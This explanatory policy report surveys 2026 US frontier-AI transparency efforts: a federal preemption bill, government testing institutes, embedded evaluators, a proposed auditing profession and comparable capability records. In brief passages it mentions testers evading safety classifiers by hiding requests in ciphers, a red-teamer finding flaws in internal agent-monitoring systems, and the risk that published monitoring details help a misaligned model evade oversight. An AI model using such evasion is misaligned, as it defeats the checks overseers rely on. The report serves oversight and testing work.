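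The leading House bill, the FRONTIER Act, would originally have barred states from imposing new duties on AI developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting, which cover most of what the state laws require. In November its Democratic co-sponsor, Lori Trahan, proposed letting stricter state laws stand. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) report in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that Democrats won both chambers of Congress, and that Trahan's version would add disclosure and audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models. Those requirements could cover the internal model in the example, but Trahan had not released the full text by late November.

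### What government institutes see and publish

UK AISI and its American counterpart, CAISI, see more than ordinary customers, but only with the developers' consent, as when CAISI tested Mythos Preview. Charnock and colleagues report that Anthropic and OpenAI also gave both institutes non-public versions of their classifiers, which are filters that detect dangerous requests. Government testers found ways to evade the filters, such as hiding requests in ciphers, and the companies used the results to strengthen them.

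Taylor, who set up the American institute, writes that it lacked, and still lacks, both the funding and the access to put evaluation teams inside the laboratories. The institute's name has changed. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* recounts that President Trump began calling AI "super intelligence" in September. By November Pistillo and colleagues were calling the institute the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

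The institutes' fullest public comparisons are of Chinese open-weight models, which they can download without permission. These reports include scores for some American models, but neither institute appears to publish a regular table covering every leading developer. Some American results may stay secret. According to Taylor, Executive Order 14409 uses a classified test of hacking ability to define which frontier models it covers. He wants the institute to publish a second set of evaluations showing what each system does reliably, where it fails and how much remains unmeasured.

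### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside a developer with access similar to its employees'. In September Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to hosting them. ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion* (2026) reports that Altman pledged to do the same at OpenAI.

Anthropic has taken the first practical step by giving METR employee-level access. METR doesn't appear to have published any findings from that programme by early December, and OpenAI doesn't appear to have announced an equivalent.

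A smaller trial earlier in the year shows what embedded evaluators could contribute. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring and securing AI agents, and found several new vulnerabilities. He could hardly have found these by reading Anthropic's system cards. But he needed Anthropic's invitation, and no law described here would require a less willing developer to give one.

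### Auditing as a profession

*Frontier AI Auditing*, published in January 2026 by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes a profession of private auditors for AI companies. The auditors would verify each company's claims about safety and security, and compare its practices with its own policies, the law and industry standards. They would also examine the company as a whole, including its internal models, because a dangerous model can cause harm even if it is never sold.

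Audits differ in how much the auditor takes on trust, so the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs):

| Level | Scope | Access and reliance on the company | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Mainly a particular system, over a limited period | Relies heavily on what the company provides | The best current practice, proposed as a baseline for all frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Adds risks across the company | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's statements | A near-term goal for the leading developers |
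| AAL-3 | The full range of relevant systems, processes and risks | Takes fewer assumptions for granted | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Continuous verification | Enough to rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

Depending on the level of the audit, auditors might need access to a model's internals and training process, and to the company's staff, governance records and records of how it divides its computing power. For the most sensitive material, a few auditors could work on the company's premises under a strict non-disclosure agreement. Auditors would give the full report to the company's board and executives, and sometimes to regulators, while the public might get a summary or redacted version.

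Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and expire when those conditions no longer held, for example after a major change to the model. This would be more useful than the yearly audit cycle in Illinois, because leading developers release models so often that a yearly audit could easily describe one the company has already replaced.

*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends that auditors protect their independence by disclosing their financial relationships and working on standard terms, so that a company can't shop around for a lenient auditor. It also recommends a cooling-off period for anyone who moves between an auditor and a developer. Such a period would have been relevant to the METR employee who discussed a job with Anthropic before helping to assess the company.

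The proposal leaves open who should pay for audits. Brundage and his co-authors want alternatives to payment by the audited company, whereas Illinois requires developers to hire their own auditors. For similar reasons, Taylor objects to a plan by Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, for a standards body funded by the leading laboratories. The body would test models that the laboratories volunteered up to 30 days before release. Some of Brundage's co-authors also have an interest in the proposal, because they work for organisations that could carry out audits, such as METR and Apollo Research.

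In September the leading American developers agreed to work with independent auditors under the White House accord. Hindustan Times describes the accord's standards as voluntary, so auditors have no right under it to see anything a company wants to withhold.

### Secrets, costs and borders

Charnock and colleagues accept that disclosure can reveal trade secrets. If a developer reported a sudden shift of computing power towards internal use, rivals might infer its strategy and speed up their own research. They suggest giving sensitive figures to regulators or auditors and publishing only summaries, or publishing some details after a short delay. These measures answer most of the trade-secret objection to confidential reporting, but outside researchers would often get the conclusion without the numbers needed to test it.

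Details of how a company monitors its models could also help an attacker, or a misaligned model, evade that monitoring. Taylor replies that the algorithms protecting federal computer systems are public, and that people trust them because they are public. His comparison supports publishing test methods, but not test questions. A published encryption algorithm remains secure because each user keeps a secret key, and testers likewise need to keep their questions private, even if they publish everything else.

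Cost is a weaker objection to these laws. Matt Schruers, head of the technology industry group CCIA, told the panel covered by Keith that inconsistent state rules could burden smaller businesses most. But SB 53's main duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue. CCIA also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. That figure covers AI laws of every kind, and Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that it depends on the group's own assumptions. METR's assessment of Anthropic took the equivalent of just over half a year's work by one person. Companies that large could afford an audit even ten times the size, though there may not be enough qualified auditors to do it.

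Detailed rules may also become outdated. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point because the technology changes faster than prescriptive rules can. California's computing threshold already illustrates the problem. By Epoch's estimates, it is about 24 times too high to cover DeepSeek-V3.2 and 17 times too high to cover Kimi K2.5, and even GPT-5 may fall below it. From January 2027, a California agency must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year, taking into account whether outsiders can verify who is covered.

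A lower threshold would not by itself bring foreign developers under control. A US state has little power over a Chinese company that only publishes weights online. Government institutes can still test those weights without the company's help, which partly makes up for this. But a model that a foreign developer keeps in-house is beyond the reach of all these laws unless the developer's government cooperates.

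### Compliance checks and capability records

Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* describes the Illinois audits as compliance audits, meant to check whether a developer meets its obligations. Developers write their own frameworks and set their own risk thresholds. Suppose one company promises to test its model's hacking ability with good tools and a large budget, while another promises a brief test with basic tools. Both could pass by keeping their promises. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) notes that the law has requirements for publishing audit results, but a reader couldn't tell from two clean audits which model was better at hacking.

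Comparing the companies would require running the same tests, under the same conditions and at about the same time, on each developer's best model, including models in internal use. None of the four regimes requires this. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) is a RAND report that language models mainly drafted and its human authors checked. It lists the lack of continuous insight into model capabilities among the field's main weaknesses. It recommends permanent evaluation teams outside the leading laboratories, with new tests and strictly guarded questions. It also warns that annual assessments would be too slow if AI's abilities advance dramatically in the late 2020s.

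The quarterly summaries could supply part of such a record. Regulators could ask developers to include their internal models' scores on a short common list of tests, with outside evaluators running or observing the tests. Publishing only the highest score, without the developer's name, would show roughly what the leading systems could do. Publishing the names after a delay would also show who had been ahead. Developers would have a strong incentive to tune their models to the list, so the evaluators would have to keep replacing the tests while giving old and new models enough tests in common to compare them.
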